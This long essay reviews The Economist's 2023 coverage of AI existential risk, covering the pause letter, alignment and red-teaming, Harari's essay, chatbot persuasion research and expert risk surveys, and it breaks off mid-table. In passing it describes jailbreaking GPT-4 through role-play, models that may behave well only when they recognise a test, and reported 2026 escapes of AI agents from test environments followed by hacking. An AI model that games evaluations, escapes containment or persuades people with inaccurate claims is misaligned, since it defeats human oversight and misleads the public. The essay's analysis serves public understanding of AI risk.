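# The Economist on AI risk in 2023, from "How to worry wisely" to the OpenAI crisis

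## The newspaper, the technology and the pause letter, to April 2023

The Economist is a London weekly that calls itself a newspaper despite its magazine format. It covers politics, business, economics and science for an international readership that includes many politicians and executives. In 2023 its editors had to decide how seriously to take the claim, which philosophers and a small circle of researchers had been making for years, that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilisation. Specialists call this an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The newspaper returned to the question throughout the year, in an April cover package, a guest essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, coverage of a public warning about extinction and of a British summit at Bletchley Park, and finally its analysis of a boardroom crisis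 at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT.

### The newspaper and its formats

James Wilson, a hatmaker from the Scottish town of Hawick, founded The Economist in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, tariffs that kept the price of grain high. Parliament repealed them in 1846. According to its *About us*, the newspaper never gave up its belief in free trade and "minimum interference by government". It has also argued that the state needs "an excellent reason" before it takes away anybody's wealth or power. This principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrain an industry, so the newspaper was always likely to be cool towards a call to halt AI development. But the principle leaves room for regulation where firms impose costs on other people, and the newspaper called for a price on carbon emissions as early as 1987.

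In 2018 The Economist had a circulation of 1.5m, more than four-fifths of it outside Britain. It likes to recall Lord Granville, a Victorian foreign secretary who waited for the next issue when he felt uncertain. In *How the Economist shaped the liberal mind*, Jacobson (2019) tells of a new recruit who asked a senior editor how to write like The Economist and was told, "Pretend you are God." Readers of its AI forecasts should allow for that voice, which sounds as sure about things nobody knows as it does about subjects the writers know well.

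The recruit was working on a leader, an unsigned editorial that gives The Economist's own view. The Economist says its staff debate the leaders each week in meetings open to the whole editorial department. Reported articles are unsigned too, but their writers quote people who disagree with one another and mix analysis with the facts. An article can lean one way without its view becoming the newspaper's. Outsiders sometimes know who wrote an unsigned piece. Wladawsky-Berger, a technology blogger, recognised a long essay in the April 2023 issue as the work of Ludwig Siegele, the European business editor, in collaboration with Oliver Morton, the briefings editor.

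By Invitation is The Economist's section for signed essays by outsiders, who give their own views. In a newsletter from The Economist (2026), the section's editor listed the president of Argentina, two Nobel laureates and a founder of Iran's Revolutionary Guards among the year's contributors.

The newspaper also had a tie to the AI industry. In 2021 its parent company's board included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Directors manage the business, but a separate group of trustees must approve the choice of editor to protect editorial independence.

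### The same question in 2015

By 2023 *The Economist* had already used the phrase "how to worry wisely", in *The dawn of artificial intelligence*, a leader of May 9th 2015. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all voiced alarm about AI, and *The Economist* thought it would be self-deception to dismiss such fears as science fiction. "The question is how to worry wisely," it wrote.

The Economist's answer started from what computers could then do. Recent advances had come from deep learning, in which a program with many layers of simulated neurons finds statistical patterns in examples. DeepFace, a Facebook system of 2014, could recognise individual faces 97% of the time. But each system did one narrow job and had no interests or desires. The Economist therefore focused on harms that narrow systems could already do. States could monitor billions of conversations, and office workers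 could lose their jobs, as the human "computers" of an earlier age had. It thought machines with a broad, human kind of intelligence were "still a very long way off" and might prove impossible. It also doubted that there was much of a business in them, since few people want a car that chooses its own destination.

The Economist did want societies to plan for such machines, and thought this easier than it seemed. It argued that bureaucracies, markets and armies are already autonomous entities with superhuman capacities and interests of their own. People hold bureaucracies to account, regulate markets and keep armies under civilian oversight. AI systems, it said, should likewise be open to scrutiny and have an off-switch, and none of this need hold back progress. The comparison is the weakest step in the leader. An army consists of people, who can refuse an order and who think at about the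 same speed as the officials watching them. Neither limit would apply to a machine cleverer and faster than its overseers, which is the kind Hawking and Musk had in mind.

The same issue carried a briefing, The Economist's term for a long explanatory article, that went further. *Rise of the machines* ran under the line "Artificial intelligence scares people—excessively so". It granted that the brain is a machine, so an artificial one is possible in principle, but gave reasons for doubt. An image classifier has no goals, and researchers could fool one into seeing objects in what looks to a person like television static. The briefing advised readers to ignore the threat of a computer takeover for now and worry about their jobs, although the newspaper had also told them that week to plan for superhuman machines. It also anticipated a later development, noting that examples with human labels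 are a finite resource and that a race was on to build systems that could learn without them.

### ChatGPT

One product of that race was the large language model, an AI system that learns to interpret and produce language from vast amounts of text. The text doesn't need to be labelled, so developers can in effect train a model on the entire internet, according to The Economist's leader of April 22nd, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (2023). Larger models developed abilities that surprised even their developers, such as solving logic puzzles, writing computer code and identifying a film from a plot summary in emoji. The 2015 leader's description of AI as "narrow and specific" no longer fit the most advanced systems.

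OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on such a model, in November 2022. A million people used it within a week and 100m within two months, for tasks such as writing school essays and wedding speeches. Time magazine reported in a video accompanying Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, that some schools banned it, Microsoft announced a $10bn investment in OpenAI, and Google issued a "code red" because it feared for its search business. Microsoft put the technology into its own search engine, Bing, and rivals hurried out chatbots. The results were erratic. Bing's chatbot suggested to a journalist that he leave his wife, and a law professor accused ChatGPT of defamation. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

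Public discussion of AI's dangers changed within months. In *Why Worry?*, Asterisk's editors recalled that in January, while commissioning an issue on AI, they expected their biggest task to be persuading anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers". By June, when the issue came out, two of the field's pioneers and Britain's prime minister had spoken publicly about the threat, and the editors were answering people who thought the alarm was hysteria.

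### The pause letter

Much of that change followed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. The letter is dated March 22nd and reached the news a week later. The institute asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

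The letter centres on four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them? And should they "risk loss of control of our civilization"? The institute added that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions. The Economist omitted the most immediate question, the one about propaganda, when it opened its April leader by quoting the other three.

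During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted a good deal from policymakers:

- regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, and a system of auditing and certification;
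- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

Six months is very little time for such a list, as the Future of Life Institute's staff conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They described the pause as a way to build political will. They also made the request sound narrower than many headlines had. AI research in general would go on, and people could keep using the systems already on the market. Only the few developers able to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, would have to stop. The staff suggested that a ceiling on the total computation in a training run could serve as a proxy for "more powerful than GPT-4". As a precedent, they cited biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA and then, at the Asilomar conference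 of 1975, agreed on rules for resuming them. They also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But it may also be too short to produce safety rules that anyone trusts.

Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed the best-known signatories as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple; Harari; Musk; and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. Kahn (2023) also highlighted Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, who was in effect asking for limits on his own industry. Bengio and Russell had advised on the text, while the other signatories learned of it only when they were asked to sign. More than 1,000 people had signed by March 29th, when Reuters published *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), and the total eventually reached 31,810. A few of the early names were false because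 the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

Objections came just as fast. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, of March 31st, reported complaints from four experts whose work the institute had cited in support, and noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Other critics thought that talk of future minds distracted from bias, misinformation and other harms AI was already causing. The institute replied that people can care about both. The Economist's April leader opposed a pause.

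### The technical problem as readers met it

The institute had written that nobody, not even their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems. *How generative models could go wrong*, a reported article in the science pages of The Economist's April 22nd issue, explained why. It began with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener had borrowed Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot stop it and floods the room.

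Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had evidence for his warning as well as a fable. Programs that learned from the record of their own games of checkers could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried about the goals people would give such machines, because a machine follows its instructions literally. A bottle factory with orders to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with bottles nobody will buy, and a machine that had learned war from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also warned that people can in theory always correct a machine, but if it works faster than they can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". That is a fair answer to the 2015 leader's point about an off-switch, since a switch protects people only if they know when to press it.

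Researchers now use the word alignment for Wiener's problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The Economist illustrated it with an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a machine ordered to make as many paperclips as it can. It covers the Earth in paperclip factories and exterminates humanity along the way, without malice. In Wiener's bottle factory, the owner loses his money and production stops, but nobody is strong enough to stop Bostrom's machine. Hardly anyone doubts that a badly chosen instruction can misfire. Most of the disagreement about existential risk is over whether a machine could become so powerful that nobody could undo the mistake.

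OpenAI had taken several precautions before it released GPT-4. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge whether a model's responses are appropriate and the developers update the model to give fewer harmful answers to similar prompts. People disagree, however, about what is appropriate. The technique also made ChatGPT much better at conversation, so, as one researcher told The Economist, a safety measure helped propel the AI race. Sam Bowman, of New York University and the AI company Anthropic, had worked on a variant called Constitutional AI, in which a second model checks the answers against written principles. This saves human labour and may catch more problems, but people still have to choose the principles.

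OpenAI also brought in the Alignment Research Centre, a non-profit, to try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. Red-teaming is one form of evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. Users still soon got past the defences, for instance by telling GPT-4 that it was playing a role in a fictional world. Bowman expected such screening to get harder as systems improved. Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to the Alignment Research Centre, raised the worse possibility that a model might learn to recognise when someone is testing it, much as people under supervision do. A good result would then be weak evidence about how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

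Developers rely on outside tests because they cannot easily see how a model works inside. A conventional programmer designs a program before writing it and can, in principle, explain what it should do. A machine-learning model develops its own rules during training, and these are often incomprehensible to people, so such models are called "black boxes". Interpretability researchers try to understand those rules. By 2023 they had reverse-engineered parts of very small models, much as neuroscientists probe a brain to find the regions involved in vision or memory, but the method became exponentially harder as models grew. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's team had turned from the goal of fully explaining a model to safety work likely to produce results within 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity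 directly.

Some researchers told the science writers that the real alignment problem lay between AI firms and society. A firm profits from a powerful model but, like a polluting factory, does not pay for the harm to others if it releases the model too early. The Economist had long wanted polluters to pay, so it probably found this the most congenial argument for regulation. Restraint by the large firms would not be enough, because people with bad intentions could modify open models to remove their safeguards. Academics had built one such model, Alpaca, on top of one from Meta for less than $600, and it matched an older version of ChatGPT on some tasks.

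The writers thought that for an AI to outwit humanity altogether, there would probably have to be an "intelligence explosion", in which a system works out how to make itself cleverer and then repeats the process. Karnofsky found this plausible if AI could one day automate research, including research on its own algorithms. Matt Clancy, an economist, thought it would require full automation. He argued that if 99% of the work were automated, the 1% that still depended on people would slow down the rest.

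## April and May 2023: the case for worrying wisely, and Harari's warning

In its leader of April 22nd 2023 The Economist rejected the pause letter and told governments what to do instead. The fear behind the letter was that an advanced AI might make poisons or viruses, or persuade people to commit terrorist acts, perhaps only because its goals differed from its makers'. The Economist wrote that such scenarios "should not be dismissed", but it judged a pause, or any heavy regulation, an over-reaction. Besides remarking that experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field, it gave four reasons, some better than others.

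### Four objections to a pause

The Economist wrote that every extreme scenario involves a huge amount of guesswork and "a leap from today's technology". This was a fair description of 2023. No existing model could do what these scenarios required, and the people who worried most could not say when one would arrive. But the letter's supporters could accept all this and draw the opposite lesson. They wanted a pause because developers did not understand their own systems, and predicting that nothing terrible will happen also involves guesswork.

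So the argument depends on who carries the burden of proof, and The Economist has always put it on whoever wants to restrain an industry. That works well only when people would survive a mistake and could correct it. In the newspaper's defence, a rule that allowed people to halt research over an unmeasured fear would have stopped many useful things, and delay also does harm if better models help chemists find drugs.

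The Economist objected in brackets that Elon Musk was launching an AI company and so "has an interest in his rivals downing tools". He did have that interest, because a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 does not restrict a firm that has yet to reach it. But one signatory's motive is weak evidence about the merits of a proposal that thousands of people without AI companies also signed. The leading laboratories had the most to lose from a halt, so the same suspicion would count against them, and the newspaper did not apply it.

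The Economist's point about resources was more original. It said that energy, money and computing power are scarce today, though many scenarios give a future AI unlimited supplies, and that people could deny them to a rogue AI. A program does need a machine to run on and somebody to pay for the electricity. But before people can cut it off, they must notice the rogue system, agree that it is one, and control whatever it is using. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that swarms of AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. An agent that can break into a computer does not need the owner's permission to use it. People might still win control of the chips and power stations, but only through a long fight.

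The newspaper also called a pause "unenforceable", without saying why. This is hard to reconcile with the point about resources. If governments can cut off the computing power of a machine that is hiding from them, they can presumably do the same to a company whose location they know. Inside one country, a government could enforce the Future of Life Institute's suggested ceiling on computation, since it would bind only a few developers.

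Coordinating a slowdown between countries is much harder. The Sunday Times' *Time is running out* (May 7th 2023) warned that any state that slows down in the name of ethics risks handing "a devastating advantage" to less scrupulous rivals. It still recommended that the leading democracies try, first by agreeing on guidelines and then by seeing how far they had to dilute them to bring in China. People who favoured a slowdown were familiar with the difficulty. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, includes it in a list of common objections: "coordinating anything with the whole world seems wildly tricky". Inspectors could probably police a pause that every large laboratory and government had accepted. The newspaper would have had a stronger argument if it had said that they would not accept one.

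In 2023 The Economist dealt with enforcement in one six-word sentence. By 2026 it was itself presenting agreement as the harder part of making AI safe. On September 15th it ran an article headlined *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*. The next day it released a podcast, *The end of the world is AI?*, in which its AI writer, Alex Hern, discussed whether a pause in "breakneck development" was possible or feasible. Human extinction was first on the programme's list of topics.

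### What the newspaper wanted instead

The Economist wanted regulation in 2023, but "for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", such as bias, privacy and intellectual property. It compared four governments' approaches. Britain planned no new rules or regulator. Existing bodies would apply existing law to AI, and ministers hoped this would attract investment and make the country an "AI superpower". America's approach was similar, though the Biden administration had begun to ask the public what a rulebook might contain.

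The European Union's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk, requiring stricter monitoring and disclosure for self-driving cars than for music recommendations. It would ban some uses, including subliminal advertising and remote biometrics, and fine firms that broke the rules. Some critics wanted governments to go further and treat AI like medicine, with a dedicated regulator, strict testing and approval before release. China did some of this by requiring firms to register AI products and undergo a security review. The Economist suspected that politics was a stronger motive than safety, since the systems' output also had to reflect the "core value of socialism".

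The newspaper thought the British approach too light. It reasoned that if AI is as important as cars, planes and medicines, then AI needs new rules, as they did. It placed the EU "closest to the mark", but thought its risk categories too elaborate and preferred a more flexible law based on principles. Firms would have to disclose how they train, operate and monitor their systems, and accept inspections. The comparison with planes and medicines also supports requiring approval before release, which The Economist did not propose. A company cannot sell a new drug, or fly passengers in a new type of airliner, until a regulator has approved it.

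Stricter measures might later seem appropriate, such as a dedicated regulator and treaties like those on nuclear weapons, "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk". To watch for that evidence, governments could create a body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The body would also study AI safety and ethics, in which companies invest less than society might wish. Unlike CERN's physicists, who run their own machines, it would have to judge models that belong to private firms. For that it would need the access that only the newspaper's proposed inspections could provide.

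The newspaper never defined "plausible evidence". Expert opinion apparently did not qualify, because the newspaper discounted a survey of AI researchers. Waiting for a demonstration would not work either, because an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to negotiate a treaty. Governments were able to negotiate the nuclear treaties after two cities had been bombed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968.

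That leaves partial evidence. Evaluators might find that a model gives a novice real help in making a virus, or that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. Agents might take computing power that nobody gave them, or AI might start to do most of the work of improving AI. A sceptic could accept any one of these findings and still doubt the rest of the argument, so a condition based on such evidence means little unless someone writes down beforehand what would satisfy it. The escapes of 2026 look like a candidate, though they show a failure of containment rather than a threat to humanity as such. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, written two years after ChatGPT's release, argues for a conditional treaty, in which governments would settle the terms before the danger is plain.

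### Harari's essay

On April 28th, six days after the leader, The Economist published a By Invitation essay by Yuval Noah Harari, who had signed the pause letter. According to its title, AI "has hacked the operating system of human civilisation". Fortune (2023) reported in March that Harari and his co-authors had already used the same image, warning that AI could "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization" through its mastery of language. Harari (2023) made a parallel argument at greater length in a talk that spring, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*.

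Harari began the talk by arguing that AI could threaten people without becoming conscious or learning to move about the physical world, as it usually must in science fiction. He saw no sign of consciousness in the AI of April 2023, and self-driving cars kept missing their dates. But he thought neither ability was necessary, because so much of what governs human life consists of language. Human rights are not written in anybody's DNA. Money has value because bankers and finance ministers tell a story that people believe, and more than 90% of it exists only as electronic information. He thought AI was beginning to handle language better than the average person, which would give it a way into every institution that language holds together.

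"Forget about school essays," he wrote, asking readers to imagine the American presidential race of 2024 with tools that could mass-produce political content, fake news and "scriptures for new cults". QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, had formed around anonymous online messages that, as far as anyone knew, people had written, but a machine might write the sacred texts of the next such movement.

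But Harari worried less about the volume of AI-generated content than about people's conversations with AI. People would argue about abortion or climate change with bots they took for human. They could never persuade the bot, which would get better at influencing them the longer they talked. They might also grow attached to it. In the talk Harari cited Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and lost his job as a result. Harari thought Lemoine was most probably wrong about the chatbot, but was interested that he had risked a lucrative career to protect it. Other people might come to rely on one AI adviser as an "oracle" and stop searching for themselves. Harari feared that if machines went on to produce most stories, laws and images, humanity could end up behind a "curtain of illusions" without knowing it.

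Harari compared AI with nuclear weapons. After 1945 governments reshaped the international order around a technology that could physically destroy civilisation, and he thought they now faced one that could destroy its "mental and social world". He said that AI, unlike nuclear bombs, can produce more powerful versions of itself.

Harari therefore made two demands. Companies should have to make new AI tools safe before releasing them, and an equivalent of America's Food and Drug Administration should enforce this. The law should also require an AI to disclose that it is an AI, since citizens cannot hold a meaningful public conversation if they don't know which speakers are human. His release rule was less restrictive than the pause letter's proposal, which would have stopped the training of stronger models. Harari said in the talk that research could continue, just as scientists study viruses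 without letting them out of the laboratory. He answered the objection that democracies would fall behind by arguing that unregulated AI would hurt them most, because dictatorships can contain chaos more easily than open societies can.

Harari and The Economist disagreed about timing. Harari wanted safety checks before release immediately, while The Economist wanted to keep a dedicated regulator as an option for later. They also wanted different kinds of disclosure. The Economist wanted firms to disclose information to inspectors, and Harari wanted AI systems to identify themselves to the people talking to them. They also differed on how AI could do the damage. The Economist pictured a rogue system that needs resources people can refuse it. Harari's AI doesn't have to seize anything, because people who trust it will carry out its goals and won't think to cut off its power. His scenario also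 has a weak point, because the AI must reach people and then be persuasive enough to overcome what they already believe.

The economist Pierre Lemieux replied on Econlib within days. He found the essay more sophisticated than "the usual Luddite scare" but rejected its remedy. He called it a "tragic illusion" to think that the state would protect people against robots "instead of unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals", and wanted individuals, companies and decentralised governments to share the technology freely. This is a serious objection to a licensing agency, which a government could turn against its critics, but a much weaker one to a rule that bots identify themselves.

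Lemieux also doubted that AI would come close to human intelligence soon. Following Friedrich Hayek, he noted that mind and culture had developed together over a few hundred thousand years, and he argued that the cost of training grows faster than the resulting gain in intelligence. His forecast now looks wrong. A reader who signed as MarkW made a better one in the comments: "Attention is scarce, not text."

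### The elections of 2024

Harari's example was the 2024 presidential race, but AI propaganda did not play the part in it that he had imagined. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use that Wired had collected from that year's elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody intended to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 deceptions could have been produced without AI, using actors or photo editors, for no more than a few hundred dollars.

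The best-known fake was a telephone message in President Biden's voice that asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6m fine and 13 felony charges.

*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence, attributes the anticlimax largely to the difficulty of persuading voters by any means. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7m persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact. Even if propaganda is cheaper to produce, it competes for the same readers, and most of them have already made up their minds.

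Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that there is too little data to conclude that AI made no difference. This matters for Harari's warning because a collection of public fakes cannot include what a chatbot told someone in private, which is what he feared most.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Researchers have since studied such conversations. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) summarises experiments around national elections in America, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. It slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with it and had a larger effect on opponents. Arguments based on evidence and policy worked better than arguments about personality. The evidence was not always accurate,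 and Vargiu and Nai (2025) stressed in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that it was less accurate when the chatbot supported the right. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested why chatbots persuade. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Harari was right that a machine is more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a message written by the same model, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

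Harari seems to have been wrong about how chatbots would persuade people. Giving the model personal information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point on average. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked far better, but the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers estimated that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. They also trained a small open model to persuade as well as GPT-4o, so a regulator that checked only the big companies' products would miss some persuasive models. The conversations lasted only nine minutes on average, so they are weak evidence of how a chatbot might influence somebody who has confided in it for a year.

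In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to human speed and length, though by then the debaters had also received extra coaching. The AI had been winning by supplying more information faster, and it showed no sign of the superhuman insight into human weakness that Harari described.

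Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. A campaign could use this effect in a close race without converting any opponents. But it would first need voters to talk to its chatbot, and the researchers, who paid their participants, acknowledge that such engagement may be hard to get outside a survey.

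Campaigns have begun using chatbots to talk with voters. Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, two days after the American midterms of November 2026, that these chatbots might give voters false information or make promises the campaign did not endorse. As for Harari's oracle, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about those elections. People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of the vote, and seldom ask whom to vote for. Most models that answered questions about voting procedure were right 92% to 95% of the time, but less often in Spanish.

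The remaining errors can be serious. On October 20th 2026 a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers traced it to a group with links to Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that by the next morning Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. The chatbots spread it by answering questions before reliable reporting was available, and did not need to befriend anyone first.

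Harari's disclosure rule would not have caught the video's makers, who had every reason to hide. People can't count on chatbots to expose such material either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which most chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced it.

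## May to November 2023: the extinction statement, the odds of disaster and Bletchley Park

On May 30th 2023, a month after Harari's essay, the heads of the leading AI companies warned publicly that their technology might wipe out humanity. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had collected their signatures for the extinction statement, a single sentence that reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

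*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta signed. The pause letter had called for a six-month halt and a long list of rules, but the extinction statement called for no particular action, so people who disagreed about the remedy could all sign it.

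In April The Economist had suspected Elon Musk of wanting to hold back his rivals. That suspicion does not fit Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who were already ahead. A cynic could still say that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, and that signing the statement required nothing of the companies. In November The Economist remarked that none of the companies had paused its own work.

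Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected to calling extinction from AI a global priority. They accepted that the year's leap in AI had brought new risks, but thought the phrase "global priorities" belonged to the most important and urgent problems facing humanity. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, gave a counterargument in the press release, saying that few people thought about pandemics before covid-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. If such institutions take years to build, preparing for even a distant danger can be urgent.

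That July, a science article in The Economist, *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, quoted the extinction statement. It began with the first test of a nuclear bomb, in 1945, when the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist, had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, because no established theory predicts how a very capable system will behave. The Economist had to rely on people's estimates instead, and two sets of them were part of the reason it had stayed calm since April.

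### The survey of AI researchers

The April leader cited a survey in which the median researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" result from AI at 5%. Of respondents, 48% put it at 10% or more and 25% put it at zero. The numbers come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at one of two big machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part.

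AI Impacts asked its survey respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as a surge in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction. The question set no deadline and left out the chance that such machines never arrive.

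A median is the middle answer, so very high answers barely move it. They raise the average more, and the average probability given to the worst result was 14%. Grace (2023) reports in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that the share of researchers who gave that result at least even odds rose from 3% in 2016 to 9%. But respondents gave the best result an average of 24%, so many of them expected AI to matter enormously but were unsure whether its effects would be good or bad.

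Worried people may be more willing to answer the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by not mentioning risk in the invitation and usually offering money ($50 in the final round), but it cannot know what the 83% who did not respond think.

The answers also contradict each other. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be a likelier cause than AI overall. Only 149 people answered the general question and 162 the specific one, so chance may account for some of the difference. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. In a later round of the survey, IFLScience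 reports, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

The survey is good evidence that worry was common among AI researchers in 2022, but it does little to show that the true risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%, because knowing how to train a model is little help in predicting how governments and armies will react to one decades later. The Economist fairly concluded that experts were divided, but almost half of them put the risk at 10% or more, so they mostly disagreed about its size.

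### The forecasting tournament

The other set of estimates gave The Economist a reason to discount the experts. Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania and Ezra Karger of the Chicago Federal Reserve helped run a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as a mix of experts in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and superforecasters, who have a strong measured record of predicting events. The 169 participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

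The Economist printed early results from the study in April. The median AI expert saw a 3.9% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster put the chance at 0.38%, about a tenth as high. In the published figures, which Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes from the July article, the experts' median fell to 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'.

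Participants in the tournament also considered a lesser catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 12% and superforecasters put it at 2.1%, a gap of less than sixfold. Even the superforecasters saw about one chance in 50 of an event that would kill some 800m people, a risk that no regulator would let an airline or a nuclear power station run.

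In April The Economist offered two explanations for the gap. People may become AI experts because they already believe the subject is momentous, and experts may be less sensitive than forecasters to differences between small probabilities. Digital Watch adds that the two groups disagreed about how societies would respond to AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's mind.

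The April leader reduced all this to the remark that experts "tend to overstate the risks in their area, compared with other forecasters". The tournament showed only that the experts' estimates were higher than the superforecasters'. Calling that an overstatement assumes that the superforecasters are right. The reason to trust them was their record on questions settled within a few years, and nobody has a record on forecasts for 2100.

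The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later assessed the tournament's short-term forecasts. It covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025, four of which concerned AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, alongside its forecasts for 2100.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
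|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (happened) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
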